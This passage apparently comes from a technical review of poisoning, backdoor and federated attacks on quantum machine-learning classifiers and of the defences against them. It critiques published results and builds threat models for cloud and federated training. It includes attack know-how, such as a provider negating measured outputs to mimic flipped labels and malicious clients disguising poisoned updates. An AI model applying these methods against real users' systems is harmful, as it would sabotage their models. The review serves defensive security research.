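In a poisoning attack, the memory returns the attacker's vectors for a fraction η of the indices. The learning algorithm runs as before and receives no indication that these vectors have been changed.

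Some quantum algorithms receive the whole training set as one density matrix ρ, an average over the training vectors. For these, Wiebe and Kumar define poisoning as replacing ρ with a ρ′ for which |Tr(ρ − ρ′)| ≤ η. As printed, this condition allows any replacement, because every density matrix has trace 1 and the difference is always zero. They probably meant the trace distance, which would make the definition consistent with replacing a share η of the training vectors, since that changes ρ by a trace distance of at most η.

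Their main proposal is a robust form of principal component analysis (PCA). A network operator can use PCA to detect intrusions by finding the directions in which normal traffic varies little and flagging new traffic that is large in those directions. An attacker who can add to the training data injects spikes along one of these directions. The variance there grows, and later attacks along it look normal. Ordinary PCA works from the matrix

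C_kl = mean[(x_k − mean x_k)(x_l − mean x_l)],

and the robust version replaces every mean with a median. Suppose that 95 of 100 values are 1 and the attacker sets the other five to 1,000. The mean rises to 51, but the median is still 1. An attacker who controls a share α of the vectors can shift a mean by an amount proportional to α and to the largest length the system accepts. A median stays within the range of the honest values as long as α is below one half.

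Medians are hard to compute in the usual quantum version of PCA, which uses the density matrix of the data as the matrix C. A density matrix is an average, and a median is not a linear function of the data, so the density matrix does not yield the median. Wiebe and Kumar's algorithm therefore reads the training vectors individually. They prove that it can be exponentially faster than existing robust methods under certain conditions. They analyse the algorithm mathematically and do not test it on an attacked classifier.

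Robust PCA would not detect label flipping, because PCA ignores labels. It is also less needed under amplitude encoding, which rescales every input to length 1, so an attacker cannot use a few very long vectors.

The paper also proposes a quantum form of bagging. In bagging, the defender trains many classifiers on different subsets of the data and combines their answers, so a few bad samples affect only some of the votes. The quantum version would hold the classifiers, or the splits of the training set, in superposition, which would let it combine many more of them than a classical computer could.

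### A vote among three models

SS-DPA, a classical defence by Levine and Feizi, gives a guarantee against flipped labels. The defender splits the labelled samples into k separate parts, trains one model on the labels of each part and takes a majority vote of their answers. The method is semi-supervised, so the models can also learn from inputs whose labels they do not use.

The guarantee follows from the split. Each label influences only one model, so one flipped label can change at most one vote. If all k models agree, the attacker has to change more than half of the votes, and the answer is therefore safe against

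⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ flipped labels.

Kundu and Ghosh tested SS-DPA against QUID, which relabels each poisoned sample as the class farthest from its encoded state. They used only k = 3 models because their datasets were small. With three models, the vote is guaranteed to withstand one flipped label if all three agree, and none if they split two to one. At poison ratios of 0.3 and 0.5, QUID relabelled about 210 and 350 of the 700 training samples. A guarantee against 350 flips would take 701 models, more than there are samples. The guarantee therefore does not apply to this experiment, and any benefit must come from averaging the models or from the semi-supervised training.

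| Dataset | Clean | QUID, ratio 0.3 | With SS-DPA | QUID, ratio 0.5 | With SS-DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.3% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Clothing | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Japanese characters | 81.3% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 37.0% | 40.7% |
| Letters | 88.9% | 72.0% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 21.0% |

SS-DPA succeeded most clearly on Japanese characters at a ratio of 0.3, where it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. It made no real difference on digits and clothing at the same ratio. At 0.5, its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 9. With only 300 test samples, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gains on digits and Japanese characters may be due to chance.

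Voting can lower accuracy when the individual models are wrong more often than right. If three models are each correct 30% of the time, independently of one another, and all the wrong votes go to the same label, the majority is correct only 22% of the time, which is close to the result for letters. But the same calculation predicts a fall to 41% on digits, where accuracy rose, so this effect is at best part of the explanation. The models are also unlikely to be independent, because a random split gives each of them about the same share of poisoned labels, and QUID's wrong labels follow a pattern that all three can learn.

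Kundu and Ghosh chose a defence that works during training because their customer can't intervene after sending the data and the circuit to the cloud provider. They found that SS-DPA takes a great deal of computation because it requires training several quantum models.

Where the poisoned labels come from an outside data supplier, the customer could try a cheaper check based on QUID's own calculation. The customer computes the average distance from each sample to the samples carrying each label and flags those whose own label is the farthest. The poisoned labels distort these averages, but not enough to hide the attack at low ratios. With two equally large classes, the average distance from a correctly labelled sample to the samples that share its label is

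(1 − ε)·d_in + ε·d_out,

where d_in is the typical distance within a class, d_out the typical distance between classes and ε the poison ratio. The distance to the samples with the other label is (1 − ε)·d_out + ε·d_in. The first is smaller whenever ε is below one half, so the check still points the right way. Kundu and Ghosh found that the nearest class matched the true label for 75% to 92% of samples, which suggests that the check would also raise some false alarms. They did not test it.

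### Label smoothing

A classifier normally learns from labels that give the stated class a probability of 1 and all others 0. Label smoothing spreads a share α of that probability evenly across all K classes, so the stated class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. The aim is to keep the model from becoming overconfident about labels that may be wrong.

Nowmi and colleagues applied smoothing with α = 0.2 while randomly flipping half of the training labels. For ten classes, the targets become 0.82 and 0.02. Without simulated noise, smoothing changed the accuracy of the quantum models by between −3 and +2 percentage points. On malware, none of the six models improved. The classical network gained 8 points on malware, from 49% to 57%, and 1 point on digits. (The text of the paper assigns the larger gain to digits, but its table of results shows it on malware.)

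A small quantum model should gain nothing from smoothing, because random flips already have the same average effect and leave the true label the most common. Smoothing lowers the true label's share from 50% to 42% and raises that of each wrong digit from about 5.6% to 6.4%. The order stays the same, so a model that learns the most common label gives the same answers. Only a model that memorises individual labels, as the classical network seems to have done, has much to gain. Because smoothing preserves the order, it also could not restore a true label that QUID had already made less common than a wrong one.

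Under simulated noise, smoothing made all six angle-encoded models worse. The 5-layer digit model dropped from 45% to 28% and the 5-layer malware model from 39% to 17%. Training on smoothed targets pushes a model's class probabilities closer together, which may make it easier for noise to change the predicted class.

Nowmi and colleagues conclude that classical defences do not transfer directly to quantum models. This conclusion is broad given that it rests partly on a test of one smoothing strength at one poison ratio. They expect smoothing to work better when fewer labels are wrong, but did not test lower ratios.

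### Filtering samples by their loss

Instead of changing how the model learns, *Q-Detection* tries to find the poisoned samples and leave them out. It relies on the observation that a model trained mostly on clean data has a higher loss on poisoned samples. A second, smaller network reads each sample's loss L_i and returns a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which is meant to be high for clean samples. Training alternates between two goals:

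- The main model, with parameters θ, minimises Σ w_i L_i(θ), so it learns mostly from samples with high weights.
- The weight network maximises Σ (1 − w_i) L_i(θ), so it gives low weights to the samples that this model finds hardest.

A badly trained weight network could direct the main model towards poisoned data. The method therefore tries each step on a copy first:

1. The defender copies the main model.
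2. The defender updates the weight network, using the losses of the copy.
3. The defender trains the copy on the newly weighted samples.
4. The defender trains the main model with the same weighting, and the cycle starts again.
5. At the end, the defender keeps the samples with the highest weights and trains a new model on them.

The quantum computer's task is to train the weight network. The method represents the network as a set of spins σ_i, each +1 or −1, with the energy

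E = Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j + Σ h_i σ_i.

The couplings J_ij play the part of the network's weights. A quantum annealer, a device built to find low-energy arrangements of spins, looks for one arrangement without guidance and another with the output spins nudged towards the desired values. The difference between the two arrangements shows how to adjust each coupling:

ΔJ_ij ∝ −[(σ_i σ_j)_guided − (σ_i σ_j)_free].

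The original tests of Q-Detection used it to filter training data for ResNet-18, a classical network, rather than for a quantum classifier. Q-Detection selected 4,000 images from a set of 39,209 photographs of traffic signs, and the researchers then trained ResNet-18 on them. They mostly simulated the annealer and other quantum solvers on ordinary computers. They measured success by dividing the share of poisoned samples among the 4,000 images by the share in a random selection. A value of 0% means that no poisoned samples remain, and 100% is no better than chance.

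With 5,000 simulated qubits, Q-Detection selected data that contained no poison from flipped labels, BadNets or Narcissus at any poison ratio. Meta-Sift, the classical method it builds on, did equally well. With 500 qubits, Q-Detection still removed all the flipped labels but failed against backdoors at higher poison ratios. When BadNets had poisoned 30% of the data, the selection made with a simulated annealer contained 3.66 times as much poison as a random one.

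The "30%" cannot mean 30% of the training set, because that last figure, 3.66 times the random share, would then be 110% of the selected images. It is probably 30% of one class. For an average class among the 43 types of sign, that would be about 0.7% of all training images, far less poison than in the QUID experiments.

Q-Detection's claimed advantage over Meta-Sift is speed. The researchers estimate 2.17 minutes for Q-Detection against 3 minutes for Meta-Sift, but Q-Detection took 69 minutes with a simulated solver. The estimate assumes that a real device would be a thousand times faster than the simulation, taking about one millisecond for each of 3,568 calls. If sending the data and receiving the answer added another 14 milliseconds per call, Q-Detection would no longer be faster.

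### Q-Detection against QUID

Nowmi and colleagues adapted Q-Detection to quantum classifiers and tested it on training sets poisoned by QUID. They ran it with simulated annealing on an ordinary computer. The table gives accuracies calculated from their ratios for a poison ratio of 0.3 and no simulated noise.

| Model | Digits, clean | Digits, QUID → with Q-Detection | Malware, clean | Malware, QUID → with Q-Detection |
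|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, 2 layers | 41.9% | 10% → 15% | 46.0% | 11% → 21% |
| Angle, 5 layers | 53.9% | 10% → 21% | 47.1% | 19% → 29% |
| Angle, 10 layers | 55.8% | 11% → 26% | 48.7% | 19% → 29% |
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 45.5% | 13% → 15% | 34.3% | 10% → 12% |
| Amplitude, 10 layers | 60.8% | 13% → 24% | 45.7% | 11% → 16% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 84.3% | 19% → 24% | 55.7% | 14% → 17% |

The defence helped in every case, usually more with angle encoding, but no model recovered more than 62% of its clean accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, the gains were at most 5 points. At a ratio of 0.1, Q-Detection slightly lowered the accuracy of five of the six angle-encoded models, while the amplitude-encoded models with 2 or 10 layers gained 2 to 7 points.

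This is a much weaker result than the complete removal of poison in the original tests. One likely reason is that most of these quantum classifiers were wrong on about half of the inputs even after clean training. A filter based on loss needs clean samples to have a low loss, but here many have a loss as high as that of poisoned samples. If the filter discards them, it removes useful training data, which could explain the worse results at a ratio of 0.1.

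QUID's labels are also harder to find than random errors because they follow a rule that the model can learn. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned samples have a low loss too. At a ratio of 0.5, similar inputs may carry the true label and the attacker's label equally often, in which case the losses don't indicate which labels are correct.

Filtering can greatly reduce predictions of the attacker's label without restoring accuracy. For the 5-layer angle-encoded model on digits at a poison ratio of 0.3, filtering cut the attack success rate from 55% to 8%, but accuracy rose only to 21%. If the success rate is the share of the same test inputs that were given the attacker's label, about 70% of the predictions were other wrong digits.

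Nowmi and colleagues write that Q-Detection offers limited benefit under noise. This matches the results for the amplitude-encoded models, whose clean accuracy under noise was already below 19%. But at a ratio of 0.3, the angle-encoded models benefited almost as much as they did without noise. On malware, Q-Detection raised their accuracy under both noise and QUID from 11%, 14% and 8% to 23%, 25% and 17% for 2, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. On digits, it helped two of the three models.

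### Clustering the measured outputs

Backdoors call for a different kind of detection, because a backdoored model has a low loss on the poisoned samples by design. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *QSentry*, look for triggered samples in the outputs of the trained circuit:

1. The defender runs every sample through the circuit and records the measured average of each qubit. With eight qubits, each sample becomes a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1.
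2. The defender compresses these lists with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in which the data is far from normally distributed.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the samples into groups. In a two-class task, these should be one large group for each class and a small one for the triggered samples.
4. The defender flags the smallest group.

Wang and colleagues tested QSentry against four attacks on a simulated 8-qubit circuit that distinguished the digits 1 and 7. Three of the attacks added a trigger to the training data: a patch, a pattern blended into the image or a sine wave. The fourth was the circuit attack QTrojan. For each attack, QSentry was given 1,000 samples, of which 5, 25 or 50 were triggered. The table shows how many samples it flagged.

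| Attack | 5 triggered | 25 triggered | 50 triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7 | 30 | 53 |
| Blended pattern | 8 | 31 | 53 |
| Sine wave | 9 | 36 | 61 |
| QTrojan | 9 | 37 | 63 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which is twice the number of triggered samples found, divided by the sum of the samples flagged and the samples triggered. The average score over the four attacks rose from 75.8% with 5 triggered samples to 93.2% with 50. The individual scores are consistent with QSentry finding every triggered sample in all twelve tests. For example, 5 found, 7 flagged and 5 triggered give 10/12, or 83.3%, which is the reported score for the patch. QSentry's only errors would then be false alarms, between 2 and 13 per 1,000 samples. Over the four attacks, these would total 13 with 5 triggered samples, 34 with 25 and 30 with 50. The F1 score rose because the number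 of triggered samples increased proportionally more than the number of false alarms.

It is surprising that QSentry found every triggered sample, because Wang and colleagues also report that the backdoors worked less often when fewer training samples were poisoned. If QSentry flagged inputs on which the backdoor had failed, it may be detecting the change that the trigger makes to the encoded image, whether or not the model has learned to respond to it. Detecting that change would still be useful, but it would not show that a model has a backdoor. Testing QSentry on triggered inputs to a cleanly trained circuit would show whether it depends on a learned backdoor. Clustering the raw pixels did worse, with F1 scores of 61% to 64% for 5 triggered samples, so the circuit's outputs do add information.

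Wang and colleagues found that QSentry did slightly better than Q-Detection in every test. The ranking is uncertain, however, because with 5 triggered samples the two F1 scores differ by only about 2 points, and one more false alarm would lower the score for the patch from 83.3% to 76.9%. They report how many samples QSentry finds, but not how well a model performs after retraining without those samples.

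The method depends on triggered samples forming the smallest group, but with ten classes of different sizes, the smallest group could be an ordinary class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small circuits with two classes and that an attacker could design triggers that leave the measured outputs almost unchanged.

Q-DIBA, which generates a different trigger for each image, may already come close to this. Its triggers keep the fidelity F of a typical digit at 0.996 or above, so a measured average can change by at most 2√(1 − F), or about 0.13. The triggered images would have to lie just across the decision boundary from where they started, so they seem unlikely to form a separate cluster. Neither group tested QSentry on Q-DIBA.

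### Spectral signatures and fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, Q-DIBA, against two classical defences. The first, spectral signatures, also looks for unusual samples. The defender takes the features that a model computes from its training samples, finds the direction in which they vary most and gives each sample an outlier score for how far it lies along that direction. A fixed trigger shifts all the poisoned samples the same way, so they should get high scores.

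| Samples | Outlier score |
|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.122 |
| Q-DIBA | 0.101 |
| Watermark, a classical backdoor | 0.168 |
| BadNets | 0.205 |
| Q-FGSM | 0.288 |

Q-DIBA's score is below the clean reference, so a defender who flags high scores would miss it. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many samples the method would flag at a given threshold. BadNets also has a raised score, although its success rate in the same experiments was only 2.8%, so a high score does not mean the backdoor works.

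The test also assumes that the defender can see the poisoned samples. In Q-DIBA the attacker controls the training, so a customer who receives just the finished model could inspect only the inputs that arrive later.

Fine-tuning needs no poisoned samples. The defender continues to train the suspect model on a small clean dataset to try to remove its response to the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored circuit on clean digits, the attack's success rate fell by about 5 percentage points but stayed above 91%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

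They attribute this to training the circuit and the trigger generator together, which they think spreads the backdoor over many parameters. But if the generator mostly produces ordinary adversarial examples, as suggested earlier, there was little backdoor to remove, and fine-tuning on clean data would probably not stop the attack. Adversarial training would then be a more suitable defence. Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning easily removes fixed triggers, but they give no results for fine-tuning a quantum model with such a backdoor, so it is unclear how well their procedure removes backdoors in general.

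### Removing known bad data

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain samples had never been in its training set. Retraining without those samples does this exactly, but approximate methods take less computation because they adjust the existing parameters. Chen and Zhang report that approximate unlearning removed the influence of corrupted data more efficiently from their quantum models than from their classical networks.

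Model size may again explain the difference. The small quantum circuits had hardly fitted the wrong labels, so they had less to forget than the classical networks. A fair comparison would start from models that had fitted the wrong labels equally well.

Unlearning also requires the defender to know which samples are corrupted, so it depends on a detector such as Q-Detection. With training sets as small as those in these experiments, the defender could instead retrain without those samples. The computation saved by unlearning would matter more for large models on quantum hardware, where every training step takes many circuit runs.

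### Results by defence and attack

Changes in accuracy are in percentage points and refer to quantum models without simulated noise unless the table says otherwise.

| Defence | Attack | Poison ratio | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PCA and quantum bagging | None | – | Mathematical analysis only | Wiebe and Kumar, who proposed them |
| SS-DPA | QUID, four classes | 0.3 | Gains of 0.3 to 7 points | Kundu and Ghosh, who designed QUID |
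| SS-DPA | QUID, four classes | 0.5 | Digits 43.9% → 49.3%; letters 30.0% → 21.0% | Kundu and Ghosh |
| Label smoothing | Random label flips | 0.5 | Changes of −3 to +2 points | Nowmi and colleagues, independently |
| Q-Detection, 5,000 simulated qubits | Label flips, BadNets and Narcissus on classical networks | 1% to 30%, probably of one class | No poison left in the selected data | Q-Detection's developers |
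| Q-Detection | QUID, angle encoding | 0.3 | Gains of 5 to 15 points | Nowmi and colleagues, independently |
| Q-Detection | QUID, amplitude encoding | 0.3 | Gains of 1 to 11 points | Nowmi and colleagues, independently |
| Q-Detection | QUID, both encodings | 0.5 | Gains of at most 5 points | Nowmi and colleagues, independently |
| QSentry | Three data backdoors and QTrojan | 1% to 10% | 2 to 13 false alarms per 1,000 samples; apparently no triggered sample missed | Wang and colleagues, who designed QSentry |
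| Spectral signatures | Q-DIBA | 20% of each batch altered, half of it relabelled | Outlier score below the clean reference | Zhang and colleagues, who designed Q-DIBA |
| Fine-tuning | Q-DIBA | 20% of each batch altered, half of it relabelled | Attack success stays above 91% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Approximate unlearning | Corrupted training data | Varied | More efficient for quantum than for classical models | Chen and Zhang |

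## Threat analyses of cloud and federated training

Every attack experiment assumes the attacker has some form of access, such as the ability to relabel samples or insert gates. Whether a real attacker could have that access depends on who supplies the data, who trains the model and whose computer runs it.

### From the data supplier to the device

Most customers reach a quantum computer through a cloud service. At present, as Kundu and Ghosh describe, the customer usually sends the cloud a separate circuit for each data sample, containing the gates that encode the sample and the current trainable angles. The provider's compiler rewrites the circuit in gates that the device supports, and the device runs it many times and returns the measured results. The customer's computer then calculates the loss and adjusts the angles.

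In this arrangement, the customer uses the labels only to calculate the loss, so they never have to leave the customer's computer. The features leave it as part of the circuit. Under angle encoding they are gate angles, and someone watching successive jobs can recognise them because they change with every sample while most of the trainable angles stay the same.

| Point in the job | Who has access | What they could alter | Attacks that fit this access |
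|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Supplier, annotator or contributor | Labels and raw inputs | Label flipping, HarmQ, QUAP |
| Storage of an uploaded dataset | Provider's staff or an intruder | Labels and inputs | QUID |
| Training by an outside firm | That firm | The whole training process | Q-DIBA, QDoor |
| Compilation | Provider or compiler supplier | Any gate, including those that carry the data | QTrojan, unitary perturbations |
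| Execution | Device operator | Control pulses, calibration, quantum states | Unitary perturbations, added noise |
| Return of results | Provider | Measured averages | Equivalent of label flipping |
| Use of the trained model | Anyone who supplies inputs | Inputs | Additive and transferred perturbations, triggers |

A provider can reproduce the effect of flipped labels without seeing any labels. Suppose a two-class model predicts a class from the sign of one measured average f, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The model gives the correct class a probability of (1 + yf)/2, so the loss depends only on the product yf. If the provider returns −f instead of f for every circuit that encodes a particular sample, the customer's training proceeds exactly as if y had the opposite sign, and checking the stored labels would not reveal the attack.

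### Five stages of an attack

Security analysts often describe a break-in as a chain of steps, which helps defenders find a step that they can interrupt. Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled Threats*, adapted this "kill chain" to quantum machine learning. The group includes staff of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for IT security, and of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Their chain has five stages:

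1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker learns about the circuit, for example from the device's power use or timing.
2. **Initial access:** the attacker gains a foothold, for example by adding altered samples to a shared dataset.
3. **Model access or manipulation:** the attacker probes the model to craft adversarial examples, changes gates or adds noise.
4. **Persistence:** the attacker leaves something behind that keeps working, such as a backdoor.
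5. **Exfiltration or impact:** the attacker steals the model or data, or causes the intended errors.

For each technique, Debus and colleagues list the attacker's role, the abilities and prior access it requires, the components it affects and possible defences. They place poisoning in stage 2 and backdoors in stage 4, but a backdoor planted through training data needs both stages. Huang and Zhang's attack could use four stages: the attacker learns the circuit's design from a side channel, computes a trigger on a proxy model, contributes poisoned samples, and later submits inputs that carry the trigger. HarmQ needs no proxy, so its attacker could skip the reconnaissance and would not need access to the quantum computer.

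Debus and colleagues found that many papers lack a formal threat model, and that researchers have yet to demonstrate a working multi-stage attack. Their account of poisoning also has gaps. Of the six works they cite on it, four come from classical machine learning or hardware security, and the other two are QTrojan and QDoor, which tamper with the circuit or its training. They also name a co-tenant (another customer whose job runs on the same chip) as a possible poisoner, but a co-tenant can disturb neighbouring qubits and has no obvious way to change the training data. They say that attacks of this kind have so far aimed to degrade a model's performance, not to produce chosen errors.

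Nowmi and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows and by whether the attack happens during training, during use or both. They put backdoors in the "both" group, which implies that a defender should check the training data and the inputs received after deployment.

However, an attacker's knowledge does not reliably indicate their position in the system. Nowmi and colleagues classify cloud providers as grey-box attackers and insiders with access to the provider's compiler or infrastructure as white-box attackers, though both may work for the same company. Their black-box group also includes data contributors, who can write to the training set. The survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues has a separate category for the part of the system under attack, but its "input level" combines changes to the classical data with changes to the encoded state, which require very different access.

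### How realistic is QUID's attacker?

QUID changes labels inside the cloud, so it does not apply when the customer keeps the labels. Kundu and Ghosh expect customers to soon upload whole datasets to avoid network delays. Their attack therefore applies to a service that trains the model for the customer.

They suggest that the attacker might be a competitor who wants to sabotage the model, or someone at the provider who wants the customer to buy more training. Someone who controls the provider's systems could achieve either aim more easily by returning random results, adding noise or changing the compiled circuit. They could also copy the model, which a competitor might value more than damaging it.

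QUID's advantage for such an insider is that the device runs the submitted circuits correctly, so inspecting the hardware would reveal nothing wrong, and the poor accuracy looks like a weakness of the model. The attack is even more plausible for an intruder who can write to the stored datasets but cannot reach the compiler or the device. That intruder also needs to know the encoding circuit, but could often guess it because many customers use standard designs.

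For circuits as small as those in the experiments, with 4 or 8 qubits, the customer can train the same model on an ordinary computer using the original data. A large gap between its accuracy and that of the cloud-trained model would be suspicious. With larger circuits, the customer could occasionally submit a small job whose outcome they already know. These test jobs should look like ordinary ones, because an insider who recognised them could avoid tampering with them.

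The cost of measuring quantum states is less of an obstacle than Kundu and Ghosh suggest. A standard reconstruction of an n-qubit state measures every qubit in each of three directions, which gives 3ⁿ combinations. At 1,000 runs per combination, one sample takes 81,000 runs for 4 qubits, 6.6 million for 8 and 531 million for 12. As noted earlier, an ordinary computer can calculate QUID's distances for common encodings. Even when simulation is impossible, an attacker working with pure states needs only the fidelity between two samples, not the full states. The attacker can measure this fidelity by running the encoding circuit U_x for one sample, followed by the reverse of the circuit for the other:

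F = |⟨0…0|U_y†U_x|0…0⟩|².

The fidelity is the probability that every qubit gives 0. A thousand runs give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.016, regardless of the number of qubits. Comparing 210 samples with ten examples from each of four classes would take 8.4 million runs. The method fails if the encoding makes nearly all fidelities close to zero, as can happen with many qubits, because all classes then seem equally distant and QUID has no basis for choosing a label.

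### Access to the quantum state

Anyone who supplies inputs can use an additive perturbation if it survives the customer's preprocessing. A unitary perturbation of classical data usually requires control of the compiler or the device, and as noted earlier, an attacker with that much control has simpler options. Debus and colleagues recommend tools that check whether two circuits are equivalent, but note that these help only if the user compiles the circuit locally. Even then, the provider could run a different circuit from the one it received.

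Unitary attacks make more sense when the data is already quantum. If a sensor or another laboratory sends quantum states over a network, someone on the route could alter them without access to the classifier. The customer has no classical pixel values to inspect, and measuring the states disturbs them. Gong and Deng's experiments on Ising states are closer to this situation than their experiments on handwritten digits.

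Splitting a circuit over several devices would give attackers another way in. Kananian and Jacobsen (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning*, describe wire cutting, which replaces a connection inside a circuit with a measurement on one device and a newly prepared state on another. A classical computer then combines the results:

ρ = Σ_i c_i · Tr(O_iρ) · ρ_i,

where O_i is what one device measures and ρ_i is the state that the other prepares. Whoever operates the receiving device can prepare altered states and so insert a perturbation in the middle of the classifier. In the decomposition that Kananian and Jacobsen give, there are eight terms with coefficients of ±½. The absolute values add up to 4, and the number of runs grows with the square of that sum. Each cut therefore multiplies the runs by about 16, and three cuts by about 4,000. Debus and colleagues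 list distribution over several parties as a defence against model theft, because no single provider then sees the whole model. The same division gives more parties a chance to tamper with it.

### Malicious clients in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties (the clients) train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current parameters, each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates. The simplest rule, FedAvg, averages them. Kananian and Jacobsen describe proposals to protect these messages with quantum communication. This can keep outsiders from reading the messages, but it cannot stop a client from sending harmful updates.

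Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta (2026), in *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?*, simulated 20 clients over 100 rounds. The hybrid models had 5 qubits for handwritten digits and 9 for colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with ten classes each. Between one and ten of the clients were malicious throughout. Each malicious client attacked in two steps:

1. In 90% of rounds, the client replaces its quantum circuit with an altered one during training and multiplies the loss by a constant above 1.
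2. The client then disguises its update. It starts from an earlier, honest-looking update, adds part of the harmful change, and rescales the result to a normal length.

This is model poisoning, since the training data stays unchanged. The 90%, which Mathur and colleagues call the poison ratio, is a share of training rounds, not samples. They tested four altered circuits, and the table gives the average accuracy across them under FedAvg, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

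| Malicious clients | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| 1 | 54.6% (41–73%) | 46.2% (35–59%) |
| 2 | 67.1% (44–76%) | 62.7% (60–65%) |
| 4 | 76.5% (66–88%) | 62.6% (58–66%) |
| 6 | 72.5% (58–81%) | 55.9% (51–66%) |
| 8 | 73.9% (71–78%) | 58.4% (50–70%) |
| 10 | 62.5% (46–73%) | 50.6% (40–58%) |

On both datasets, one malicious client did more damage on average than ten. This is hard to explain, because an update of normal length from one client in 20 makes up only about 5% of the average. Small effects could add up over 100 rounds, but ten clients should then have a larger total effect than one. Mathur and colleagues point to the uneven distribution of classes among the clients and to abrupt changes in which updates the robust aggregation rules select. FedAvg does not select among updates, so the second reason cannot apply to these results. The uneven data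 could matter if the single malicious client happened to hold many of the examples of some class. Each value is an average over five runs, and the spread between those runs would show how much the results depend on this kind of chance.

Two of the four altered circuits should also have no effect as the paper defines them. The "Grover" attack reverses the phase of one basis state after the clean circuit, and the "sign-flip" attack applies exp(−iφZ) to one qubit. The model then measures Z on its qubits, and neither operation changes the result of a Z measurement. Yet the Grover attack with one malicious client caused the largest drop under FedAvg, from 92.7% to 41.0% on digits. Either the simulated circuits differ from the equations, or the damage comes from the enlarged loss and the disguised updates. A control in which malicious clients keep the honest circuit but carry out the rest of the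 attack would distinguish these explanations. If the damage stayed the same, the attack would have little to do with quantum computing.

Mathur and colleagues call the attacks stealthy backdoors, but they measure only the loss of ordinary accuracy and do not report how often a trigger works. A server with a small set of clean test images would immediately detect a 50-point drop in accuracy, even if each update looked normal.

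They also replaced FedAvg with five rules designed to resist malicious clients. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps several such updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, Mud-HoG uses each client's history of gradients, and FLGuardian screens updates for signs of poisoning. The accuracies under attack below are averages over all four attacks and all numbers of malicious clients. The averages for FedAvg were calculated from the individual results.

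| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 92.7% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 56.1% |
| Mud-HoG | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 50.7% |
| FoolsGold | 89.2% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 49.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.0% | 69.8% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| FLGuardian | 76.5% | 55.2% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| Krum | 48.1% | 46.8% | 32.6% | – |

Mathur and colleagues conclude that the robust rules reduce the damage in many settings. On average, however, the best of them beat FedAvg by only 2 points on digits, and all four robust rules with a reported average did worse than FedAvg on photographs. Krum lost little accuracy on digits under attack because its accuracy was already low without one. It was low because Krum relies on a single client's update in each round, and no client's data represents all ten classes well.

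Federated training does not protect against altered inputs either. In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) found federated quantum models as fragile under evasion attacks as centrally trained ones. They added adversarial training to the federated process and varied the share of clients that took part. Robustness halved when they sorted the data by label before dividing it, so that each client saw only some of the classes. Realistic tests therefore need to include unevenly divided data.

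In the simulations, every client has its own quantum computer, but Kananian and Jacobsen point out that such hardware is scarce and expensive. Most clients would probably rent time from a cloud provider, and if several chose the same one, a single insider there could tamper with all their updates.

### Evidence from deployed systems

In all the experiments on universal, transferred and poisoning attacks described so far, including those run on real quantum devices, researchers attacked classifiers they had trained for the purpose. These experiments show what an attacker could do with a given level of access, but not how easily an outsider could gain that access to a commercial service or how often anyone tries.

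Some evidence from real machines concerns the reconnaissance stage. Debus and colleagues cite side-channel attacks tested successfully on IBM hardware. Nowmi and colleagues argue that attacks on quantum models are no longer merely theoretical, citing work on interference between qubits and on copying models through queries. Such attacks could reveal a circuit's design or help an attacker build a surrogate, but this evidence does not show that anyone can poison a customer's training data.

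A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Nowmi and colleagues describe the field as nascent, so there may be few models worth attacking. Victims might also fail to recognise an attack. In the intrusion-detection study, the accuracy of unpoisoned models varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, so a customer could easily mistake moderate poisoning for an unlucky run. This difficulty is not evidence that hidden attacks are happening, however, and an attacker has little to gain from sabotaging a small digit classifier that an ordinary network outperforms.

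A controlled test on a commercial service, with the provider's consent, would be more informative. One team would train a model as an ordinary customer, while another would attack it from a single role, such as a contributor who controls 1% of the samples. The testers could record how far the attackers got, what access they needed at each stage and whether the customer noticed.
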